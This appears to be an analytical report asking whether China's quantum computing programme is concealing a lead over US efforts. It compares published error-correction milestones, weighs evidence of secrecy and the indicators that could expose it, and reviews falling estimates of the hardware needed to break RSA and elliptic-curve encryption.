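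The measured lag depends even more on the choice of milestone than on the choice of date. In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), Google's distance-5 code beat its distance-3 codes only narrowly. USTC published nothing on codes of that size until it had a distance-7 code that worked, which is why the third row shows a long lag. If the milestone is a Λ of at least 2 at distance 7, no Chinese group seems to have published a matching result by December 2026, more than 27 months after Google's preprint.

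USTC was ahead of Google on another milestone. In December 2021 it posted *Realization of an Error-Correcting Surface Code with Superconducting Qubits*, which reported repeated error correction at distance 3 using 17 qubits of Zuchongzhi 2.1. A group in Zurich had posted a similar experiment earlier that month. Google posted its distance-5 paper seven months later.

After Google's Willow, the next American results to check would be IBM's. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors fell with code distance on selected patches of an IBM chip. It appeared in October 2026, ten months after USTC's result, so an analyst who compared China with IBM instead of Google would put China ahead on this point.

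All these lags are between publications, and critics of the comparison argue that Chinese laboratories are ahead of what they have published. No result was a hidden lead once it was published, because rivals and the public could read it on the same day. USTC's team also disclosed some of its work before publishing results. It told Physics World that it planned to demonstrate error correction on Zuchongzhi 3.0, and according to Ivezic it has since said that it is working on code distances 9 and 11.

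### From storing information to computing with it

The experiments at distance 7 stored a logical qubit but did not compute with it. To compute, a machine must make logical qubits interact while correcting their errors. Lattice surgery does this by merging two neighbouring patches of qubits, measuring along the boundary between them, and splitting them again, which can leave the two logical qubits entangled. Experimenters score the result by its fidelity, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.5 proves entanglement.

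Two Chinese groups reported lattice surgery between surface-code qubits in the summer of 2026. In June, *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) described work on a 125-qubit system at Zhejiang University. The team entangled two distance-3 logical qubits with a fidelity of at least 0.532, after discarding the 82% of runs in which they detected leakage.

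USTC followed in July with an experiment on Zuchongzhi 3.2 that discarded no data. Lin and colleagues built a logical CNOT, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another, with an average fidelity of 0.643. Their two single-qubit operations reached about 0.85. Together these operations generate the Clifford set. Shor's algorithm also needs specially prepared "magic states", which USTC lists as a later step. Google's team had posted an experiment on magic states in December 2025. Lin and colleagues estimate that physical errors must fall by about half before larger codes clearly improve their logical operations.

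An American chip did better a few months later. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists at the University of Sydney and IBM used IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk processor to entangle two logical qubits with a fidelity above 93%. They kept only the 40% of runs in which the qubits had started without a detected error. In a simpler version of the experiment they kept every run, and their measurements still imply a fidelity of at least 90%. USTC's CNOT takes more steps, so the fidelities are not directly comparable. The error rates for stored qubits are easier to compare, and they also favor the IBM chip. They were below 1% per round on its best patches, 1.3% to 2.0% at USTC and about 2.8% to 3.7% at Zhejiang.

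The American hardware performed better. The Chinese groups published first if one excludes Google's earlier lattice surgery, which used a different error-correcting code and appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

China has shown much less in computing with many logical qubits. A Harvard-led team used up to 48 in an experiment published in December 2023, although it mostly detected errors and discarded the affected runs instead of correcting them. No Chinese group seems to have published anything on that scale. The USTC and Zhejiang experiments each ended with at most two logical qubits, although USTC's CNOT temporarily used a third patch.

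### Light, atoms, ions and silicon

China's clearest early lead was in photonics. In December 2020 Pan's group announced Jiuzhang, which sends pulses of light through a network of beam splitters and counts the photons that come out of each exit, up to 76 in the first experiment. Predicting the pattern is very hard for an ordinary computer. China led by eighteen months, until the Canadian company Xanadu reported a comparable machine in June 2022. Ivezic's statement that no Western laboratory has matched Jiuzhang at comparable scale is therefore hard to accept. Jiuzhang performs only one narrow task, comparable to random circuit sampling, and cannot run Shor's algorithm. A newer Chinese photonic computer went online in June 2026 on a cloud service open to researchers worldwide, according to China Daily's *Breakthrough unveiled in quantum computing* (2026).

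In neutral-atom machines, lasers hold single atoms in place and switch on interactions between them. Tsinghua University reports fidelities of 99.95% for one-qubit operations and 99.5% for two-qubit operations. The Harvard group had reported the same two-qubit figure in 2023. Another Chinese team has put two independent arrays of atoms into one processor (Bradley, 2026, *China unveils first-of-its-kind 'dual-core' quantum computer*). In this type of machine, the Americans' main advantage is in error correction rather than basic operations.

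The Chinese record is thinner for the remaining two types. A Tsinghua group ran a simulation on 300 trapped ions in 2024, an unusually large number, but American companies have published results from far more accurate general-purpose machines. Chinese announcements mention qubits in silicon and similar semiconductors only briefly. A Beijing conference's November 2026 list of the year's ten main results includes a long-lived qubit in germanium, according to Eastmoney's *2026量子科技十大重大成果发布* (2026). A thin record is weak evidence that little work is being done, particularly for silicon, where a company might have commercial reasons to say little.

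### What analysts count

Governments usually want to assess a whole country, but laboratory results cover only a few teams. In 2022 RAND, an American research institute, proposed four groups of indicators: scientific research, government activity, private industry and technical achievement. Edward Parker, a physicist there, described the Chinese as "fast followers" in 2024. That description fits the below-threshold result of December 2025, which came about a year after Google's, but it fits Jiuzhang and the lattice surgery of 2026 less well. Ivezic rejects the label altogether.

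The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, used countries' shares of highly cited papers in its June 2026 assessment. These shares show whether a country has many good researchers and in which subfields, but they change slowly, because papers take a year or more to collect citations, and they can't show whether one laboratory has pulled ahead. For example, Chinese authors might write 300 of the 1,000 most cited papers in a year, including six by the team with the best processor. If that team stopped publishing and nobody took its place, China's share would fall from 30% to 29.6%. That change is too small to notice in the national figure, though the team's competitors would notice that it had stopped publishing.

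Investment and industry activity in quantum technology are hard to compare between China and the United States. Ivezic puts China's total government investment at an estimated $15 billion, but such totals usually combine computing with communication and sensing, and they don't show what the money bought. Figures for private investment miss most of the work in China's state laboratories. They are more useful for the United States, where companies do much of the research and want to impress investors.

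The Origin Wukong machines, a series of Chinese superconducting quantum computers, have completed more than a million tasks for users around the world, according to *China's homegrown 'Origin Wukong' superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. The count shows that the machines run reliably enough to serve customers, but not how difficult the tasks were, and it would not include a machine reserved for the government.

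Outsiders learn more from direct access than from any of these counts. The Sydney physicists could test IBM's processor because customers can use it over the internet, and they found that a few bad qubits were limiting the performance of its larger codes. Leaving those qubits out cut the error rate of one distance-5 code from 1.9% to 0.9% per round. Outsiders assessing Zuchongzhi 3.2's error correction have to rely on what its team chose to measure and publish.

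## What China's quantum programme keeps secret and what would reveal it

Judging by its publications, USTC is roughly one to two years behind Google in error correction. Some American analysts suspect that China has better machines than it shows. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici 2025), now often quoted on this point, is a November 2025 staff paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to the paper, the Commission "assumes" that China is aggressively pursuing a CRQC and "deliberately obscuring" where its most sophisticated programmes are and how far they have got.

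### The case for concealment

China would have a strong motive to hide such a machine, and it has unusual control over the people who could build one. Most of its quantum research takes place in state laboratories, and most of its leading quantum companies are spin-offs from them. Two large private competitors, Alibaba and Baidu, left the field when they closed their quantum laboratories in November 2023 and January 2024, reportedly under government pressure to centralise control.

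The state also restricts what scientists publish and where they travel. Weifeng Zhong, a researcher at George Mason University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Is China's quantum computing breakthrough all that?* that officials must approve papers from China's State Key Laboratories, and that publishing a state secret can mean years in prison. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, reports that institutions hold the passports of "strategic scientists" and return them only under strict conditions. It adds that Pan Jianwei, who earned his doctorate in Vienna, can reportedly no longer travel abroad.

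Pan heads the national quantum laboratory in Hefei. Construction began with an investment of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but the laboratory's annual budget is not public. Ivezic writes in *China's Quantum Computing Hardware* that Pan told local officials the laboratory's technology would be "of immediate use to the armed forces".

Foreigners see less of this work than they used to. In 2019 the Canadian physicist Barry Sanders was spending two to three months a year in USTC's Shanghai laboratories, according to *Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution* (2019). In 2024 MERICS brought together about 20 quantum researchers based in Europe, some of whom called China's programme a "black box".

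Americans have also misjudged China before. In The Wire China's *The Quantum Edge* (2022), the analyst Elsa Kania recalled that a couple of years earlier, American companies and researchers had seemed fairly confident that they were about a decade ahead. If they could be that wrong about a programme that published its results, they could easily miss a better, secret one. China could run both at once, and the published record might look the same as it does now.

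### What the sources document

The Commission's claim is an assumption, and the staff paper gives no source for it. In a more cautiously worded appendix, the Commission presumes, "for the purposes of this recommendation", that China is "likely concealing" its most advanced efforts. The Commission is asking Congress for significant quantum funding in that recommendation. An official deciding when to replace encryption may be right to assume the worst, but that does not make it probable. According to the staff paper, nobody has independently verified many of China's reported breakthroughs, so secrecy might be hiding weakness as well as strength.

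The passport rule is better documented, but it isn't specific to quantum research. MERICS bases it on a newspaper article about travel curbs on Chinese state workers in general. MERICS gives no source for the report about Pan, and its later page *Quantum* mentions a keynote speech he gave in Germany in June 2025, though he may have spoken by video. That November, the Berlin science conference Falling Walls also listed his team's satellite work, in *Breaking the Wall of Practical Satellite QKD* (2025), but the entry doesn't name the speaker.

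Alibaba and Baidu closed their laboratories, but the reason is uncertain. A company that expected no income from quantum computers for ten years might have closed its laboratory without any pressure. Baidu gave its equipment to universities, according to Ivezic, which would be unusual if the work were moving into a secret programme.

China's quantum programme has military ties. In June 2026 Hunan province's science department announced plans to fund a quantum project led by the National University of Defense Technology. It gave the public five working days to object, but put the project description behind a login. Military interest is a weak sign of a hidden lead, however, because the American armed forces are also interested in quantum computers. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars that supports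 18 quantum computing companies.

Zhong inferred from the approval rule that if officials let a paper appear, they probably do not think it is much of a breakthrough. The published record would then leave out China's best work. But officials did approve USTC's below-threshold result, a necessary step towards a codebreaking machine. They may have been holding back something better. A simpler explanation is that Google had published the same milestone a year earlier, so there was little left to protect.

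### The claim that papers run 18 to 24 months late

Ivezic writes that "several analysts" believe Chinese publications may trail actual capability by 18 to 24 months because of internal review, classification and strategic timing. He names none of them and says he cannot verify the figure. The website quantum.security has since repeated it but also credits unnamed "analysts", so the figure has no traceable source.

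If USTC takes much longer than Google to publish its results, it could be ahead despite publishing later. USTC published its below-threshold result 16 months after Google did. If Google published six months after its experiment succeeded and USTC waited 24 months, USTC would have reached the milestone two months before Google. If USTC waited 18 months, it would have reached it four months after Google.

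The claim is hard to reconcile with what USTC said at the time. Its below-threshold paper appeared in December 2025, so a delay of 18 to 24 months would mean the experiment succeeded between December 2023 and June 2024. Yet the team announced Zuchongzhi 3.0, an earlier chip in the series, in December 2024, and told Physics World that it still planned to demonstrate error correction on it. If the claim is true, the team presented as a plan something it had already done on a better chip. Secret programmes do mislead people in this way, but slow paperwork alone would not explain it.

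Ordinary publishing can also cause delays this long, as it did with Google's 70-qubit sampling paper. A shorter Chinese delay, perhaps six months, is entirely possible and would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

### Researchers who stop publishing

Chinese quantum physicists still publish their work, unlike American and British fission researchers, who had stopped publishing by 1942. In January 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Nature* on work with its 78-qubit processor, Chuang-tzu 2.0, according to The Star's *Chinese scientists put quantum chaos in ‘slow motion’* (2026). Teams at USTC and Zhejiang University both published important experiments that summer.

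A small secret team would be harder to spot. Suppose 200 physicists regularly publish Chinese papers on superconducting qubits, and about 30 of them stop each year because they graduate, retire or change jobs. If a secret project recruits ten more, 40 stop instead of 30. Chance alone would produce a number that high about one year in twenty. A project could also recruit new graduates who have hardly published, or let its staff keep publishing on last year's chip while they work on the next one. It would be much more noticeable if a team's leader stopped publishing.

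Foreign colleagues might hear about such moves, but Chinese researchers have fewer of them. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) calls China's approach "notably insular". By 2023, fewer than one in ten quantum papers from EU countries had a co-author based in China, by MERICS's count. This is partly because public funders of quantum research in Europe have become reluctant to support projects with Chinese partners. The loss of contact makes secrecy easier, but it would have happened even if China had nothing to hide.

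### Grant calls, tenders and company accounts

In late September 2026 Hefei National Laboratory invited proposals for quantum materials, devices and equipment. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Solicits Bids for Major Quantum Hardware Initiative to Accelerate Tech Autonomy* (2026) reports that up to six organisations could apply together, and that any group not led by a company had to include a maker of scientific instruments. The call shows outsiders what the programme still wants Chinese suppliers to develop. But it gives no indication of what the laboratory's own researchers are working on, because they were barred from applying. Its publication rule gives little sign of secrecy, since at least 20% of the main papers must appear in Chinese journals but the rest can be published abroad.

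Open calls also account for little of the money. China's national science foundation planned to spend at most 54 million yuan over three years on about ten small projects, two medium ones and six large ones in one quantum programme (*第二代量子体系的构筑和操控重大研究计划2025年度项目指南*, 2025). That is less than 1% of the initial investment in the Hefei laboratory. The national total is uncertain. The Wire China (2025) cites a $15.3 billion estimate that the consulting firm McKinsey published in 2022. McKinsey's figure came from an unpublished government plan, and MERICS tried to verify it but could not.

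Public targets are a poor guide to what the best laboratories can do. A government task list, *量子科技揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, set targets for 2026 that included electronics able to control at least 1,000 qubits and, for teams using the surface code, a distance of at least 5 with operations on one logical qubit. USTC had already stored a logical qubit at distance 7 by the end of 2025. The officials who wrote the list may have meant the targets as a minimum for the whole industry. They might also know nothing of any secret programme, as most of Biopreparat's staff knew little of theirs.

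Tenders may become more informative. Jamestown Foundation's *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* finds that Chinese policy documents in 2026 often call for buying hardware with clear specifications. An analyst could learn from such tenders what a civilian buyer needs and when, but the armed forces can buy without a public tender.

Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about their customers, income and research spending. QuantumCTek, which Pan's team founded in 2009, has had to publish accounts since it joined the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020. A prospectus from Origin Quantum, which makes the Wukong machines, would therefore be more useful than its press releases. Origin Quantum's disclosures so far do not suggest a hidden lead. In 2021 it planned to reach 1,024 qubits by 2025, but by Ivezic's account it reached 72. Its qubits held their energy for about 15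 microseconds, compared with 68 for Google's Willow. But a secret programme would more likely be in a state laboratory, which does not have to report to shareholders.

### Refrigerators, helium-3 and lasers

Dilution refrigerators keep superconducting qubits cold enough to work. Few companies make them, and Finnish, British and American firms held 70% of the market before China began to build its own. Outsiders can learn from refrigerator sales who is equipping a laboratory. In 2022, for example, Britain refused a licence to export one company's refrigerators to China. The Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences then bought three from Bluefors, a Finnish company, for 18 million yuan.

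Export controls at first reveal more about who is buying quantum equipment. By late 2024 seven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, had begun to require permits to export it. The British, Canadian and American rules cover refrigerators that can remove more than 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. A company that wants to export one has to tell its government who the buyer is. Refused applications also provide information.

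The controls also give Chinese laboratories a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. In February 2024 QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui province announced factory production of a refrigerator that removes 450 microwatts of heat at the same temperature, and the centre was already developing a 1,000-microwatt model. MERICS found no evidence that Bluefors's exports to China continued into 2024. Foreign governments cannot ask QuantumCTek for its customer list, as Finnish officials can with Bluefors. QuantumCTek could also supply Pan's laboratory without shipping anything out of Hefei, where both are based.

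The controls are only part of the reason for this shift. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 already called for technological self-reliance, and QuantumCTek's refrigerator appeared seven months before the American rules, though Washington had put the company on a trade blacklist in 2021. Ivezic cites a warning from RUSI, a British defence institute, that the controls "may even be counter-productive" because they guarantee Chinese manufacturers a market.

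Some foreign records remain useful. Federici wrote in late 2025 that China's machines still relied heavily on imported cooling, optical and control components. China also advertises many of its substitutes for imports. In June 2026 a state nuclear company announced that it could mass-produce silicon-28, purified silicon used in one type of quantum computer. Chen (2026) reports in *China is a step closer to self-reliance* that production had until then been concentrated in Russia, Europe and supply chains linked to the United States. Such announcements show that a Chinese supply exists, but not who buys from it or how much they buy.

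Helium-3, a rare gas that dilution refrigerators need, may be harder to replace. MERICS says it comes from Russia and the United States, as a by-product of their nuclear weapons. An unusually large Chinese order might alert an American supplier. But Russia would have little reason to report one, and China could presumably collect some of the gas from its own nuclear weapons.

None of this would reveal a neutral-atom machine, which needs lasers instead of a dilution refrigerator. China's 100-qubit Hanyuan-1 runs at room temperature and fits into three equipment racks, and companies in Wuhan supplied its lasers. Vidal Bustamante and Burke note that few firms make lasers of the necessary quality, so large foreign orders could stand out. But the same precision optics have military uses, so a buyer could explain the orders another way.

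Purchases are also better evidence of a machine's size than of its quality. A secret chip with half the error rate of Zuchongzhi 3.2 might need only one extra refrigerator, or none if the team already had a spare.

### Cloud machines and buildings

Since October 2025, outside users have been able to run programs on a 105-qubit machine of the Zuchongzhi 3.0 type through Tianyan, a cloud service run by state-owned China Telecom. In principle, they can measure its errors themselves instead of relying on USTC's figures. The service advertises more than 37 million visits from over 60 countries, but most of those visits probably did not involve testing the processor.

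Tianyan's owner chooses which machines to put online, so they show outsiders only the minimum that China can do. The 105-qubit machine went online ten months after USTC described its chip in a preprint. China Telecom and its partners also announced a 504-qubit chip in December 2024, but Ivezic could find no error rates for it. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell much about what the chip can compute from its number of qubits.

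Buildings and electricity use reveal even less at the present scale. People's Daily Online's *量子科技如何从实验室飞向“寻常百姓家”？* (September 2026) showed a computer from the Zuchongzhi 3.0 series being installed in Hefei. It consisted of a white barrel in the middle of a laboratory and, behind a wall, a unit that looked like the outdoor part of an air conditioner. A satellite could not distinguish this room from the one next to it. A codebreaking machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits would be much harder to hide.

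### Reasons to publish

A series of well-known successes helped Pan and other Chinese quantum scientists win money from Beijing when they lobbied at the National People's Congress and elsewhere. A scientist who hid his best results would lose much of the fame that makes such lobbying work. He could still report them privately to the leadership, which is how Soviet biologists raised a great deal of money.

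The government also seeks publicity. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Pulls Ahead in Quantum Communications Security* observes that state media constantly promote quantum breakthroughs in dramatic terms. In November 2026, for example, China News Service's *中国首款可互联中性原子量子计算机“乾阵”原型机在合肥发布* announced a prototype neutral-atom computer designed to link up with others. This publicity is evidence that China doesn't routinely hide its progress. It is weaker evidence against a hidden codebreaking machine, which would be far more valuable if kept secret. A government can publicise some work while hiding other work, as the Soviet Union did when it celebrated Gagarin's flight but concealed its biological weapons.

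Media coverage also makes China look stronger than it is. In October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese scientists had used a quantum computer to break "military-grade encryption". Experts considered this an overstatement, according to The Washington Times (2024), but MERICS repeated the main claim as fact. So foreign estimates of China's abilities can be too high as well as too low.

The shortage of skilled people is probably the strongest reason to doubt that China has a large hidden programme. Hefei alone has nearly a third of the country's quantum companies, and building superconducting processors takes tacit knowledge that only a few groups have. A separate secret team would need some of those groups' best engineers, which would weaken the public programme. The closure of Alibaba's and Baidu's laboratories may have freed some staff, but it also left fewer places to train new ones.

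A state could avoid this problem by having the same people do both secret and published work in the same laboratory, with the same refrigerators. That arrangement would be the hardest to detect, but it would limit how far the secret work could get ahead. USTC researchers spent part of 2026 on an experiment from which they concluded that their hardware errors had to fall by about half. If they already had such hardware, they put a lot of effort into publishing results from a worse machine.

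### How large a hidden lead could be

USTC's published results trail Google's by 16 months on the below-threshold milestone and by more than 27 months on the stricter test, an error suppression factor of at least 2. By a rough calculation, if China's best unpublished work is one year ahead of its papers, it is still behind Google's published results on both tests. If it is two years ahead, it leads those results by eight months on the first test and trails them by more than three months on the second.

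| China's secret work is ahead of its papers by | Below threshold | Suppression factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months behind Google | at least 15 months behind |
| 2 years | 8 months ahead | at least 3 months behind |
| 5 years | 44 months ahead | at most 33 months ahead |

For China to be three years ahead of Google on the stricter test, its secret work would have to be more than five years ahead of the best work it has published. Google has unpublished results too, so the gap would probably have to be even larger.

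China's real abilities could plausibly be one year ahead of its papers. That would take only slow approval, some deliberate timing and equipment that the laboratories already own. A two-year gap is possible, but the team would have had to mislead people about its plans. A five-year gap looks very unlikely, because it would require either a second group of excellent engineers whose absence nobody has noticed, or that the known group has been publishing obsolete work since about 2021. The public evidence is therefore consistent with China being level with the United States in hardware, or slightly ahead, but gives little support to a lead of several years.

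This estimate will become less certain as China buys more of its equipment at home and fewer foreigners visit its laboratories. It also covers only what the public can see. American intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit insiders, so they may already know about a lead that is hidden from the public.

The estimate covers hardware only. Purchases, staffing and buildings would not reveal that a Chinese mathematician had found a way to break encryption keys with a tenth as many qubits as known methods need.

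## Could a codebreaking quantum computer be built in secret?

Edward Parker, a physicist at RAND, argued in 2023 that nobody is likely to develop a codebreaking quantum computer in secret. He gave four reasons. A secret builder would have to stay far ahead of a well-funded commercial industry. It would need some of the few people at the forefront of the field, whose colleagues would notice if they left or stopped publishing. The machine might draw 125 megawatts, a significant fraction of a coal-fired power station's output. Companies would probably find profitable uses for quantum computers before anyone could break encryption keys with one, and they would announce their success.

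The power figure assumed a machine with 20 million physical qubits. By the end of 2026, the smallest published designs needed fewer than 30,000.

### Falling estimates

Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, and Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to under a million in 2025. In February 2026, a group based in Sydney proposed a design with fewer than 100,000. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the proposal serious work but warned that the design's error-correcting codes are harder to engineer.

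Two more papers appeared within hours of each other on 31 March. The Google-led *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed using neutral atoms instead. That paper came from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Oratomic, a start-up that launched the same day.

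More estimates appeared in the autumn. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) considered a type of superconducting qubit that by itself suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) used the hardware Gidney had assumed and made the arithmetic more efficient.

| Published | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware |
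|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting |
| May 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | under a week | superconducting |
| February 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 98,000 | about a month | superconducting, with long-range connections |
| March 2026 | elliptic curve, 256 bits | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | superconducting |
| March 2026 | elliptic curve, 256 bits | about 12,000 | 264 days | neutral atoms |
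| March 2026 | elliptic curve, 256 bits | about 26,000 | 10 days | neutral atoms |
| March 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 102,000 | 97 days | neutral atoms |
| October 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 23,000 | 3 days | cat qubits |
| October 2026 | elliptic curve, 256 bits | at most 30,000 | 1 hour | cat qubits |
| November 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | 2.7 days | superconducting |

The lowest figures depend on denser error-correcting codes, which store many logical qubits in one shared block. One of Cain and colleagues' codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, not counting the extra atoms that check for errors. Such codes need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to wire on a chip, but lasers can bring distant atoms together by moving them across an array.

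Nobody has built hardware that meets the assumptions behind these low figures. The neutral-atom estimate assumes that one round of error checks takes a millisecond, while a recent experiment needed several. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have computed with only about 500. The ten-day figure also assumes a way of doing many operations in parallel that simulations have tested only on a small scale. Without it, the smallest version, with just under 10,000 atoms, would need two to three years to break one elliptic-curve key and about a century to break an RSA key. The October estimate assumes cat qubits that flip by accident about once in a hundred years, far less often than any measured so far. If they flip about once an hour, the RSA attack needs 45,000 of them. Most of the paper's authors work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits.

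The number of qubits needed to break RSA on the best-understood hardware has therefore hardly changed since May 2025. The Google estimate is lower mainly because elliptic-curve keys are shorter. It also assumes hardware closer to existing machines, with error rates of 0.1% and connections only between neighbouring qubits.

The estimates are still improving in other ways. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, cite a later design that needs about as many logical qubits as one of Google's but 40 million of the most demanding operations instead of 70 million. They also show how an attacker can use a less accurate machine by computing for longer. Their best scheme splits the attack on one key into 102 short runs. The largest run is about a quarter the size of the original, measured as logical qubits times operations, so the machine can tolerate a logical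 error rate about four times as high, but the attack takes almost nine times as much computing in total. That would be too slow for a thief trying to intercept a payment, but it might be acceptable to an intelligence agency reading old messages.

### Three megawatts instead of 125

Parker and Vermeer (2023), in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, explain where the 125 megawatts came from. They started with a simple product:

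energy = running time × number of qubits × power per qubit

The only unknown was the power needed per qubit. Google's 2019 processor, Sycamore, drew about 26 kilowatts, nearly all of it for cooling. IBM was planning refrigerators that would each hold up to 4,158 qubits. If each refrigerator also drew 26 kilowatts, the power per qubit would be 6.25 watts. Twenty million qubits would then need about 4,800 refrigerators and 125 megawatts. Breaking one RSA key would use about $64,000 of electricity.

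At the same 6.25 watts per qubit, the 500,000-qubit machine in Google's estimate would draw 3.1 megawatts, and it would need about 120 refrigerators. That is less than half the 8.65 megawatts that Summit, an American supercomputer, drew in one test. The electricity to break one elliptic-curve key would cost less than $100.

This calculation is only a guide, because a refrigerator uses about the same power however many qubits are inside it. A D-Wave machine with over 5,000 qubits of a more limited kind draws about as much as Sycamore did with 53. The total depends on how many qubits fit into each refrigerator. If each held 105, as Google's Willow does, half a million qubits would need about 4,800 refrigerators drawing 124 megawatts, almost exactly Parker's original figure. One refrigerator would be enough if IBM succeeds in building one that holds a million qubits.

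Parker and Vermeer also left out the ordinary computers that would process the error checks, a task that might need as much computing power as one of the world's top 500 supercomputers. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites a much lower estimate of one to two milliwatts per qubit, or at most a kilowatt for the whole machine. That is hard to believe for a machine built like today's, since the compressor of a single refrigerator draws about ten kilowatts.

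These figures don't apply to neutral-atom machines, which don't use such refrigerators. A machine with 26,000 atoms might fit in an ordinary laboratory building, though nobody has built one.

Parker's third argument is therefore much weaker now. A government could run a three-megawatt machine in an existing computer centre, where its electricity use would not stand out. Buying the parts would be riskier. An order for 120 very large refrigerators would attract attention, at least from the governments that license such exports, though the public would probably not hear about it.

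### Competition, and a look inside the NSA

Commercial competition has grown since 2023. Babbush and colleagues name 18 companies working on five types of hardware. A secret programme would have to beat all of them, including any that succeed with a type of hardware the programme has neglected.

However, Parker assumed that companies would have to describe their machines in reasonable detail to attract customers. Babbush and colleagues expect companies to become less open as they get closer to building machines worth selling. They also think latecomers could move quickly to build a codebreaking machine, perhaps using stolen designs. American law already restricts some disclosures. Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, notes that since September 2024 a company has needed a licence to share controlled quantum technology with nationals of certain countries, even inside its own American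 laboratory.

Competition therefore makes it unlikely that an unknown group is far ahead of the whole industry. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the leading company has a better machine than it admits, or shares one with its government. IBM, for example, kept its method of attacking ciphers secret for about twenty years after discussions with the NSA.

Leaked documents give a rare inside view of a secret quantum programme. In January 2014, Steven Rich and Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The agency was trying to build "a cryptologically useful quantum computer" as part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. Much of the work took place under classified contracts at a laboratory in College Park, Maryland. One near-term aim was complete control of two semiconductor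 qubits. Physicists in Innsbruck had entangled 14 trapped-ion qubits in 2011. According to the Post, the NSA believed it was level with laboratories funded by the European Union and the Swiss government, and nothing in the documents suggested that it was closer to success than anyone else.

This supports Parker's view of competition. The NSA had an obvious motive, a large budget and decades of experience in secret computing, yet it had no apparent lead. The $79.7 million also paid for other research, so the agency probably spent far less on quantum work than the $1.2 billion that American quantum start-ups had raised by 2023.

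But the documents are almost thirteen years old and cover one agency. Snowden may not have had access to the most closely guarded projects, and the NSA could have expanded its work once open research began to make progress. The public learned these details from a leak rather than from signs such as power consumption or missing physicists, although a programme of this size would have left few such signs.

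### Who would have to disappear

Parker cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent for such a visible departure. He added that this sign would become less useful as the industry grew and more experts worked out of public view at companies.

The people who could lead such a project are still easy to identify. The neutral-atom estimate lists nine authors, all affiliated with Oratomic and five also with Caltech. If all nine had gone to work for a government laboratory instead, other physicists would have asked why within weeks.

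However, a secret builder now needs fewer of the experts who design quantum algorithms. A government can copy published circuits without hiring anyone or revealing its interest, and open competitions keep improving those circuits. On one public leaderboard described by Guang and colleagues, contributors cut the product of qubits and operations for the main step in the elliptic-curve attack by 86%. Sharma and Lau cite another group that used a language model to guide its search for better RSA circuits.

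Building the hardware still takes engineers with tacit knowledge, but a government could hire them without removing them from public view. It could pay for secret work at an outside laboratory, as the NSA did in College Park, or let a company continue its public research and classify only the best machine. The second argument is therefore good evidence against a new secret laboratory staffed by famous scientists, but weaker evidence against a secret project inside an organisation that already employs them.

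### Will useful applications come first?

In 2023 Parker cited an estimate that simulating a catalyst for capturing carbon dioxide would take 20% as many qubits as running Shor's algorithm. If so, a chemical company could use quantum computers well before an intelligence agency could break keys, and everyone else would take the company's success as a warning.

That order is no longer clear. Twenty per cent of 20 million qubits is four million, eight times Google's current estimate for breaking an elliptic-curve key. Estimates for chemistry have fallen too, so comparing an old figure with a new one proves little, but codebreaking is a much easier target than it was when Parker wrote. There may also be fewer profitable applications than investors hope. Aaronson wrote in late 2025 that the main known uses had changed little in 25 years. They were simulating physics and chemistry, breaking encryption,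 and eventually some modest gains in fields such as optimisation.

Parker also argued that an owner who used the machine only for spying would give up billions of dollars in commercial income. A government might accept that loss, as governments do with other expensive intelligence systems. It could also avoid much of the loss by owning the machine openly, selling time on it to chemists and secretly using it at night to break keys. Outsiders would still know from the useful applications that codebreaking was possible, so this part of Parker's argument holds if those applications do come before codebreaking.

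### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Oratomic published a statement with its March paper to explain why it was releasing the results in full. It argued that withholding them would slow the field, and that credible numbers would serve governments and industry better than speculation. But according to Ivezic, it also warned that progress towards a codebreaking machine "may not be externally visible". The remaining steps would be small improvements in design, control and software, not a sudden increase in size.

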